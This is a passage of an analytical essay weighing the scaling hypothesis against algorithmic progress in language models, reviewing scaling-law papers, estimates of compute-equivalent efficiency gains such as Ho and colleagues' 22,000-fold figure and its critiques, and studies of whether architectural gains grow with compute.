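Amodei counts the scaling laws for language models as one of several confirmations of this hypothesis. Three years earlier, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he had told Patel that the idea came from his first job in AI, building speech recognition systems at Baidu. He added layers to recurrent networks, trained them for longer and gave them more data, and saw consistent improvements each time. Later he saw similar patterns in robotics and in the video game Dota. So Amodei, a co-author of the paper, already believed something like the broader conclusion, based on wider evidence than the paper contains.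 It is hard to tell from a single recollection, though, how much that early evidence would have persuaded anyone else.

People who accepted this view thought that compute had replaced ideas as the main limit on progress. They thought better algorithms would still help, but that the field no longer needed them to advance.

### Those who resisted

According to Branwen, the AI company DeepMind disagreed with OpenAI on this point. He describes its approach as reproducing the abilities of a mammalian brain module by module, using more compute to search more effectively for "the right algorithms". In his account, each module had to be invented before it could be scaled up. Branwen opposes this approach, and he inferred part of his description from what DeepMind chose to work on.

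A later objection is that the models need too much data. In the 2026 interview, Patel attributed it, in a loose paraphrase, to Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" Amodei considers a statement of nearly the same hypothesis as his own. According to this objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Today's models do need them, which suggests that an algorithm is missing.

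Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, because models train on trillions of tokens and no person sees trillions of words. He guessed that it would not matter in practice. In his view, pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and a trained model can adapt quickly to new material in its context. The scaling laws can't be used to tell whether he or the objector is right, because they describe how one method improves with more data, not whether another method could reach the same loss with a thousandth as much.

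Some sceptics of the scaling hypothesis were disputing how much a lower loss would improve a model's abilities. *larger language models may disappoint you*, for instance, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. One could accept or reject that prediction and still believe that algorithms matter a great deal.

The transformer is the hardest case for both camps. If it had never been invented, OpenAI might have spent its money on a giant recurrent network, seen the loss level off and stopped there. Scaling would then have helped little until someone found a better architecture. But researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs before 2017, so someone else might well have found a similar design a year or two later. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the answer depends on how much of the earlier work on attention one assumes would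 also have been missing.

A milder position is that most reasonable architectures would improve with scale in the same general way, from different starting points. This may be true, but large algorithmic gains would still be possible, because an architecture that starts at a lower loss would need less compute to match the others at every scale.

### Shape, settings and algorithms

The step from the 2020 results to the broader conclusion treats three kinds of choice as if they were one.

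| Kind of choice | Examples | What the 2020 experiments covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Depth, width, attention heads | Wide ranges, at several model sizes |
| Training settings | Learning rate, batch size, dropout | Learning-rate schedules on one small model; some batch sizes; one dropout rate |
| Algorithm | Kind of layer, optimizer, training objective | Brief comparisons with LSTMs and recurrent transformers |

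The shape experiments only compared versions of a design that already worked. Every transformer had attention, a residual stream and normalization between layers, so comparing transformers could not show how much those inventions helped. Kaplan and colleagues compared different ways of handling context only in the LSTM experiment, where the architecture made a clear difference to performance on later tokens.

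There is also a mathematical reason to expect small effects when researchers vary a good design. At the best value of a setting, the loss stops falling and begins to rise, so the curve of loss against that setting is nearly flat around that point. Small changes in either direction raise the loss very little, however important the setting is.

The paper's analysis of model size shows how misleading this flatness could be. For any target loss, some model size reaches it with the least compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size need at most 20% more compute. Someone who tested only that range might conclude that model size hardly matters, which is the opposite of the paper's main finding. Outside the range, the extra compute needed grows quickly. By the same formulas, the most efficient model stops training when its loss is about 10% above its converged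 value, and a model 3.5 times smaller has a converged loss 10% higher. The smaller model can therefore only approach the target, however long it trains, and even smaller models converge to a higher loss.

The shapes varied too widely for the result about depth and width to come only from testing models near the optimum. But by 2020 engineers had been improving transformers for over two years, and most of the models started from sensible choices for everything else.

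There is less evidence on training settings. Kaplan and colleagues tested learning-rate schedules on one small model, and later work found large effects in shorter runs. They also did not tune dropout or try other forms of regularization, the methods that discourage a model from memorizing its training text, and they warned that improvements in these could change their results. To save memory, they trained the models above a billion parameters with Adafactor instead of Adam, and the trend still extrapolated well to the largest sizes. This mildly supports the idea that the optimizer matters little near convergence, though the two optimizers are closely related and nobody compared them at the same model size.

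Batch size is a setting that clearly did matter, and the paper corrected for it. Up to a certain critical size, a larger batch lets training finish in fewer steps with little waste. Beyond it, the extra text in each step helps less and less. Kaplan and colleagues fitted

$$B_{\text{crit}}(L) \approx \frac{2 \times 10^8}{L^{1/0.21}} \text{ tokens}, \qquad C_{\min} = \frac{C}{1 + B/B_{\text{crit}}},$$

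where $B$ is the batch size used and $C_{\min}$ is the compute that very small batches would have needed. The standard batch was 524,288 tokens. At a loss of 4 nats, the critical size is about 270,000 tokens, so the standard batch used nearly three times the minimum compute. At 2.5 nats, the critical size is about 2.5 million tokens and the excess is only around 20%. Small batches take more steps, so they are not always the better choice, but a setting that can triple the compute needed for a given loss is hardly a detail. Adjusting for it changed the fitted exponent for compute from 0.057 to 0.050.

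The remaining premise, that scale lowers loss predictably, is the best supported of the three, but it does little to support the conclusion. The straight-line trend in loss comes from making models larger while keeping the algorithm roughly the same, so it doesn't show where the line for another algorithm would lie.

If anything, the small exponents in these laws make algorithms look more valuable, because achieving even a slight reduction in loss through scale alone takes a lot more compute. If loss fell faster with scale, an algorithm that gave the same reduction would save less compute.

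### Most proposed improvements to transformers do little

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) provided the best evidence for the broader view. By then researchers had published many changes to the transformer, usually reporting improvements, but few had come into general use. The team, mostly at Google, rebuilt many of these changes in one codebase and compared them with the same baseline, in pretraining and on later tasks such as summarization, question answering and translation.

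Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Many of those that helped were minor, such as a different activation function in the feed-forward layers, or had been developed in the codebase the team used. Narang and colleagues suspected that reported gains often depend on implementation details.

This evidence is much more relevant than the shape experiments because it concerns changes to the algorithm itself. It also explains why experienced researchers came to distrust claims of better architectures. If a typical published improvement disappears when another team rebuilds it, relying on more compute looks safer than relying on new ideas.

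But the typical idea is a poor guide to how much the field gains from ideas, because engineers can ignore the changes that fail and keep the few that work. Suppose only one proposal in twenty helps, and each success cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.5. A hundred proposals would contain five successes, which together would reduce the compute 7.6-fold if their benefits multiplied. Whether benefits multiply is an empirical question, and some improvements surely overlap.

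The 2021 result has held up in part. Some of the small changes that did well in it are now standard, including the gated activation function and simplified normalization used in Meta's Llama 2. Mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only some of a model's parameters for each token, also did well and are now used in many large models. However, the comparisons of recurrent and hybrid models described above suggest that larger changes can help too. In the comparison by Merrill and colleagues, the transformer needed about 1.5 times as much compute as the hybrid. Both models came from the same team and codebase, so the gain might not hold up in the kind of test that Narang and colleagues ran.

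### The reply that only a few properties count

In Amodei's view, a network needs a few basic properties, such as access to long contexts and stable training, and once it has them the remaining design choices matter little. He told Patel in 2023 that with an LSTM "the slope would be different", because some things are very hard to represent without the transformer's ability to attend far into the past. Bad numerical conditioning was another obstacle to avoid. If scaling ever stalled, he thought the wrong architecture would be one possible explanation. Branwen would add that the network must train efficiently on the available hardware.

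Later work on recurrent networks fits this account quite well. Models without attention caught up with transformers on average loss after researchers gave them larger states and a way to train in parallel. Attention seems to have been one good way to get the necessary properties, but not the only way.

The reply contradicts most of the original conclusion. Attention, normalization and residual connections are all algorithmic inventions, and the transformer came twenty years after the LSTM. A difference in slope is also the most valuable kind of algorithmic difference at large scale. Gains that are "mostly about efficiency" still matter when compute limits everyone, because an algorithm that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is as useful as having ten times the compute.

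The list of basic properties could also expand to include whatever turns out to work. Any improvement that makes training more stable could count as better conditioning, and any that improves long-range recall could count as better access to context. To be testable, the claim has to be that two designs that train stably and use long contexts will perform about equally well. The transformer and the hybrid that Merrill and colleagues compared both do these things, so the factor of 1.5 between them is a fair measure of how close the claim is to being true. That factor is small compared with the growth in compute since 2020, but it came from a single change of layer.

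### Forecasts and limits on compute

If algorithms mattered little, forecasters could predict AI progress mainly from spending on chips, and a legal limit on training compute would hold capabilities roughly where they were. But if algorithms keep improving, developers can train more capable models under the same limit every year. To keep models below a fixed level of ability, regulators would then have to lower the limit over time. If the compute needed to reach that level fell by half each year, they would have to halve the limit each year.

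## Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can measure how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. They usually express it as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute an older method needs to match a newer one. Suppose a method from 2016 needs 800 units of compute to reach a loss of 3 nats, and a method from 2020 needs 100. The gain is 8, which means the compute needed halved three times in four years, or once every 16 months. Such gains multiply with growth in compute, so a team with ten times the compute and the newer method can train a model that would have taken 80 times the original compute with the older method.

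There are two main ways to estimate the gain. One is to train old and new models to the same level of performance and compare the compute each one needed. The other is to collect published results from many years and fit a scaling law that also depends on the date.

### Training old and new models to one target

Hernandez and Brown (2020) took the first approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They worked at OpenAI and published the paper in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper. Tom Brown also co-wrote the scaling paper, and he and Hernandez thanked Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei for their help. Hernandez and Brown treated the two lines of work as compatible and suggested using the new scaling laws to estimate how much compute old methods would need to match recent ones when it would be too expensive to find out by training.

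Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained a series of later networks from public code and noted when each one reached that level. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, according to figures from its creators. The gain is therefore

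$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} \approx 44,$$

which corresponds to a halving of the required compute every 16 months. Most of it came from needing fewer passes. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer hardware, would have given a factor of 11.

Newer networks did not always need less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet, although it eventually reached a higher accuracy. The 44-fold figure is based only on the most efficient network at each date.

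The figure also depends on details of training. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. The newer networks originally cut the rate in steps, and many of them reached the target just after the first cut. Smoothing the schedule often reduced the compute they needed by a factor of 2 to 4, but made no meaningful difference to their final accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues had found schedules mostly irrelevant near convergence, and this experiment shows that such a setting can still change the compute needed by a factor of four when training stops earlier.

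Hernandez and Brown thought 44 was probably too low. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so the calculation leaves out the compute AlexNet saved over its predecessors. They argued that the first system to achieve something new might represent a gain of 100 or more. They had also done little to tune the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which was far below their final accuracy.

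For translation, they estimated that a transformer needed 61 times less training compute to match Seq2Seq, a 2014 system built from LSTMs, at translating English into French. They did not retrain either model. Seq2Seq had taken about $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for its full training, and its creators reported that it passed Seq2Seq's quality about 20% of the way through. Dividing $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ by a fifth of $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ gives 61.

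The transformer's design accounts for only part of this gain. Against GNMT, a 2016 Google system that combined LSTMs with attention, the transformer's gain was only a factor of 9. The two comparisons use different levels of quality, so dividing 61 by 9 doesn't give the size of the earlier gains, but the larger figure covers three years of improvements. Even the smaller figure is far above the factor of 1.5 to 2 that separated the 6-layer and 48-layer transformers in the 2020 shape experiments.

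### Fitting a law to published results

Each retraining experiment gives a result for one target, and another target could give a different result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to avoid this limitation for computer vision in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. It fitted a scaling law with a time trend to about a hundred published models and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

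In this approach, algorithmic progress is the improvement that growth in model size and data does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the economic growth left over after accounting for inputs. Fitting a scaling law averages over many targets, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that it needs a lot of data and assumes a form for the law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

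Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the method to text. They gathered results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, and 231 had all the information they needed: a publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and a loss on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, a benchmark with more training text that also comes from Wikipedia. They began with the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced parameters and data with "effective" versions that grow with the year of publication, $Y$:

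$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}.$$

$Y_0$ is a reference year. If $a$ is positive, a newer model performs like an older, larger one, and if $b$ is positive, it performs like an older one trained on more text. The preferred version omits the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Ho and colleagues chose this version after comparing about 90 alternatives by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

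Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates $a$ and $b$ add, and the required compute halves every $\ln 2/(a + b)$ years. The fitted values are about 0.06 a year for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the model many times to resampled data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that median rate, the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

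The split between $a$ and $b$ is much less certain than their sum. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, because a fit with a higher $a$ and a lower $b$ describes the data almost as well. Ho and colleagues therefore could not tell whether newer methods made better use of parameters or of text.

### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Compute itself grew by about a million times. Together, they give a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

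The 22,000-fold gain was calculated by compounding a rate, not observed directly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with an enormous amount of compute, so there is no old model that a new one could match with so much less.

Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Even the choice of start and end dates matters, because halving every 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400 over nine years and 20,000 over ten. Over nine years, the two ends of the 95% interval give factors of about 190 and 17 million. The calculation also assumes that each improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small models as in large ones, which Ho and colleagues warn is doubtful. For example, they calculate that switching from the 2020 advice on model size to that of Hoffmann and colleagues reduces the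 compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Applying every modern improvement to a tiny model would therefore not necessarily make it perform like a huge one.

### How much of the improvement came from scale

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between scale and algorithms. Because the benefit of either depends on how much of the other is already in place, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. It introduces the factors in every possible order, records how much each one adds when introduced, and averages the results. The table totals their figures separately for scale (more parameters and data) and algorithms (better use of each).

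| From | To | Scale | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs Ho and colleagues examined, scale accounts for roughly 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%. This is some of the best quantitative support for the view that scale matters most. But the shares depend heavily on how much more compute developers chose to buy, which was about a million times more. If spending had grown more slowly, the same algorithmic progress would have had a larger share. Ho and colleagues favour the growth in compute as the explanation for the decline in algorithms' share, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer appeared.

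The third row's figure for the move from an LSTM to a transformer is two years of average progress, because the law behind the table assumes steady progress from year to year and has no separate term for architecture. The figure would be the same if nothing important had happened in those years.

### The transformer's sevenfold gain

To measure the transformer's own contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term that multiplies the predicted loss by a constant if the model is a transformer. The data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The transformers' reducible loss was 4.6% lower than the law would otherwise predict (95% interval 3.0 to 7.0%).

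To match this by scale alone, an older architecture would have to reduce both terms of the loss formula by 4.6%. In the main fit, the exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, so it would need

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.954}\right)^{1/0.068} \approx 2.0 \text{ times the parameters and } \left(\frac{1}{0.954}\right)^{1/0.040} \approx 3.2 \text{ times the data},$$

or about 6.5 times the compute. The exponents shift a little when the transformer term is included, and the same sum then gives about 9. The published estimate is the median of 100 refits, a gain of 7.2 with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. It applies to a budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the estimate is 6.6.

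The conversion depends at least as much on the exponents as on the 4.6% fall in loss. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, the same fall would be equivalent to only a 2.6-fold increase in compute. The wide interval reflects both this sensitivity and uncertainty about the transformer.

On these figures, the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. However, its advantage over an LSTM grows with the length of the passage, and Ho and colleagues did not control for context length. They roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. The estimate of the transformer's value could also miss an indirect benefit, since an architecture that trains efficiently on large clusters makes it worthwhile to buy more compute.

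### Objections to the fitted estimates

Compute grew as algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to separate. If every model from 2020 had used both more compute and better methods than every model from 2016, a fit could attribute nearly all the progress to either one. Ho and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Models published in the same year differ greatly in size, however, which reduces the problem by helping to identify the effect of scale.

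Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the differences within a year are themselves misleading. The fitted law gives all models from the same year equally good algorithms, although some developers are plainly ahead of others, and developers know how good their methods are when they decide how much compute to use. Whitfill simplifies the law to its data term, takes logarithms and adds $\varepsilon$, the amount by which a developer's methods are better or worse than the average for that year:

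$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta b (Y - Y_0) - \beta \varepsilon.$$

Ho and colleagues could not observe $\varepsilon$. Their estimate of progress, $b$, is the effect of one year divided by the effect of more data, $\beta$. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, $\beta$ includes part of the effect of their skill, so it is too large and the estimate of progress is too low. But developers with poor methods might instead use extra data to keep up with more skilful rivals, which would make $\beta$ too small and the estimate of progress too high.

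In simulations based on the real dates and dataset sizes, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between developers' skill and the size of their datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Some evidence hints at the second kind of bias. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04. If this bias explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and accepts that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

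One such reason, which Ho and colleagues note, is that about 80% of their models with known compute lie between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Another is that the experimental figure comes from a law with an irreducible loss, so the two exponents do not measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues tried versions with an irreducible loss and got similar exponents, but their data could hardly determine the value of that loss.

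A ninefold error would also put the true halving time above six years, which is hard to reconcile with more direct comparisons. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched GPT-2 or two other well-known models with less compute, and found halving times between 6 and 15 months. These comparisons rest on few models, and their results vary with the reference model, but they do not use $\beta$. The bias Whitfill describes is probably real, but nobody knows its size or direction.

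The test scores are also open to objection, because researchers split text into tokens in different ways and may have moved over time towards evaluation methods that gave better results. Ho and colleagues doubt that either problem could explain gains as large as the ones they found. They concede that they cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of better training text.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. If this is right, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and past rates of algorithmic progress would be a poor guide to what better algorithms could achieve without more compute.

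### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text does not reflect post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length before answering. Recent estimates of efficiency gains therefore use benchmarks, and most are higher than the estimates based on loss.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The original GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, $F$:

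$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + q.$$

The slope $k$ is the benefit of more compute, and $q$ (called $b$ in the paper) is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Compute and algorithms improve together over time, which could distort $k$, so the paper measured $k$ within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, which largely removes this problem.

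The average slope was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among the most capable models at each date, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. Following the models with the highest $q$ instead gives a factor of 9.

With only four models in each family, $k$ is uncertain, and the result is very sensitive to it.

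| Models used to estimate the slope | $k$ | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring date | 0.22 | 2.7-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 6-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |

The full range of estimates, including statistical error, runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. A regression on all the models that estimates the effects of compute and date together gives a factor of 20, while taking the slope from all the models without regard to date gives 2.7. Both results come from largely the same data, so the gap between them shows how much the correlation between compute and date can affect the estimate.

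Ho and colleagues doubt the Llama 3.1 result but had no firm reason to exclude it. They had too little data to test whether efficiency gains are larger at larger scales. Testing this requires experiments, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the improvements it tested in small models produced only a small combined gain.

An estimate based on prices is lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined the cost of running models at a given level of performance. It used only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and found a threefold improvement a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Amodei, despite his view that cleverness does not matter very much, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Both figures are close to the estimate from Wikipedia text,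 but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cost of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates.

### Catching up with earlier models

The highest of the prominent estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability with less compute once some model has shown it. For each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the falling compute. The required compute falls by a factor of about 60 a year using a weighted average of the lines, and by a factor of 16 using the median.

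Catching up can be much faster than progress by the leading developers. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how to reach it. It can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, in which case the small model's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the larger one. That omission hardly matters to someone worried about dangerous abilities spreading, since the larger models will exist anyway. But the resulting efficiency factor does not measure how much better a new algorithm is than an old one when both are used to train models from scratch.

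Critics have also objected to the method. The lines for different scores imply that the compute required falls by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 each year, which suggests that small choices in the data have large effects. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used a great deal of compute. A model with far lower estimated compute reached the same score about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. However, removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the average only from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so the result does not depend mainly on these two models.

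Two other criticisms are harder to answer. Newer models may score well partly because their developers trained for those benchmarks, or because the questions had leaked into the training text. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which the comparison of training compute leaves out. The reply to the second criticism is that the extra compute per task is usually small. That is reasonable if the concern is whether someone can misuse a model, but less so if the aim is to measure efficiency.

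MIRI's overall estimate, about 20-fold a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, is more cautious than the title. A critic who considered the method unreliable still agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and expected one recent level of performance to need about 13 times less compute a year later.

At the other extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size are held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress. Holding model size fixed also leaves out any improvement that mainly helps larger models.

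## Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold progress assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But if better methods raise the exponent of the loss curve, the saving grows with compute, and the growing benefit of one old invention can be mistaken for a steady series of new ones.

### How the gain depends on compute

Suppose the reducible loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ with an old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with a new one. The new method matches an old run of compute $C$ when it uses an amount $C_{\text{new}}$ that satisfies

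$$b\,C_{\text{new}}^{-\beta} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_{\text{new}} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

$$\frac{C}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is a constant, $(a/b)^{1/\alpha}$. If $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with $C$ as long as both power laws hold.

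In this formula, $C$ is the old method's compute. If $C$ is instead the new method's compute, the gain is $(a/b)^{1/\alpha}\,C^{\beta/\alpha-1}$, which grows faster with $C$. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the old method needs 16 times as much compute to match a new run of a million units. But the new method needs a tenth of the compute to match an old run of a million units, a gain of 10. Both figures are correct, so an estimate of a scale-dependent gain means little unless it specifies which run it starts from.

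### Studies that found equal exponents

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a paper from Baidu, compared three kinds of word-level language model: two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs, and recurrent highway networks, which do several steps of computation for each word. The exponent for training data was 0.0656 for all three, to within about 1%. The four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones at every dataset size, a gap that 25% more data would close. In character-level models, the Adam optimizer lowered the loss by about 5% compared with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer. That improvement is equivalent to 1.7 times the data, but the exponents were nearly the same, at 0.095 and 0.094.

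Two models can have the same exponent for data but different exponents for compute. As the training text $D$ grew, the best size for a two-layer LSTM grew as $D^{0.69}$ and for a four-layer one as $D^{0.78}$. If the number of passes through the text stays the same, compute grows as $D^{1.69}$ and $D^{1.78}$. Dividing the shared data exponent, 0.0656, by 1.69 and 1.78 gives compute exponents of 0.039 and 0.037. The difference is small, but over a millionfold increase in compute it would roughly double the two-layer model's advantage.

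*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compares designs that differ more. Its models, each with about 300 million parameters, learned to translate English into German from up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was an ordinary encoder-decoder transformer, one was a decoder-only transformer like GPT, and one was a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three. The fitted constants imply that when data is the limiting factor, the hybrid needs only about 8% more data than the ordinary transformer to reach the same loss, and this percentage is the same at every loss.

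This finding is weaker evidence about LSTMs than it seems. The hybrid still had attention in its encoder, and translating single sentences requires little long-range memory. Bansal and colleagues also fitted one shared exponent instead of one for each design, so they could have missed a small difference. They say they do not know whether the finding would hold for very different architectures.

### Studies that found unequal exponents

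The clearest early contrast between LSTMs and transformers comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both on 23,000 hours of recordings of people speaking to voice assistants at home, to predict the next few hundredths of a second of sound. Both had an irreducible loss of 0.306, but the compute exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving the reducible loss would take 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer.

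By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows as $C^{0.15}$, or about 1.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. LSTMs did better at small sizes, so a small experiment would have favoured them even though transformers do better at scale. Droppo and Elibol gave each design its own best ratio of width to depth, but used one learning-rate schedule and reported no uncertainty for the exponents. They also measured loss as the average absolute error in the predicted sound, not cross-entropy, so the exponents do not carry over to text.

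*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) covered more designs. They trained over 100 language models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters and fitted a line to performance against compute for each architecture. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, although some variants reached a lower loss at particular sizes. Small changes, such as gated feed-forward layers (0.49), reduced the slope slightly. Replacing attention with lightweight convolutions, which mix information only between nearby words, reduced it to 0.32. Performer, which approximates attention using less compute, had a slope of 0.25.

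The ranking partly depends on individual models. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, has a slope of only 0.23, but Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled its largest version badly. Excluding that version, its loss fell from 2.01 to 1.56 as compute rose sevenfold, while the ordinary transformer's fell from 2.47 to 1.61 as compute rose 28-fold. Both correspond to a power-law exponent of about 0.13, so the apparent weakness of mixture-of-experts comes from one poorly scaled model. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for Performer and the convolutional design, which do seem to fall behind.

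Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the slopes describe the effect of enlarging a model while the amount of text stays fixed. They don't measure the gain from dividing a growing budget well between model and data. Together with the earlier studies, the slopes suggest that minor changes mostly move the offset, while changing how a network gathers information from its context can alter the exponent.

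### Sorting inventions by their need for compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction to classify well-known inventions. It calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at high compute.

| Advance | Estimated gain in training compute | Class |
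|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7 to 11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | about 1 | Dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalization | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster | Independent |

The estimates of the gains come mainly from published comparisons, but their classification is based partly on argument. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory when a model generates text. That saving matters more for large models but has little to do with training compute.

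Sanderson and colleagues then tested several of these changes on GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84 in the smaller model and 1.42 in the larger one. Rotary encoding gave gains of 1.87 and 1.35, and combining both with FlashAttention gave 3.5 and 1.8. These supposedly compute-independent gains shrank considerably when the model roughly doubled in size.

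The results for the compute-dependent changes are hard to interpret. Sparse attention's gain rose from 0.52 to 0.96 and multi-query attention's from 0.67 to 0.93, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their classification. But both changes gave the larger model a lower minimum loss than the baseline's, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. The experiments covered only two model sizes and the paper reports no repeated runs, so they are weak evidence of which inventions' gains depend on scale.

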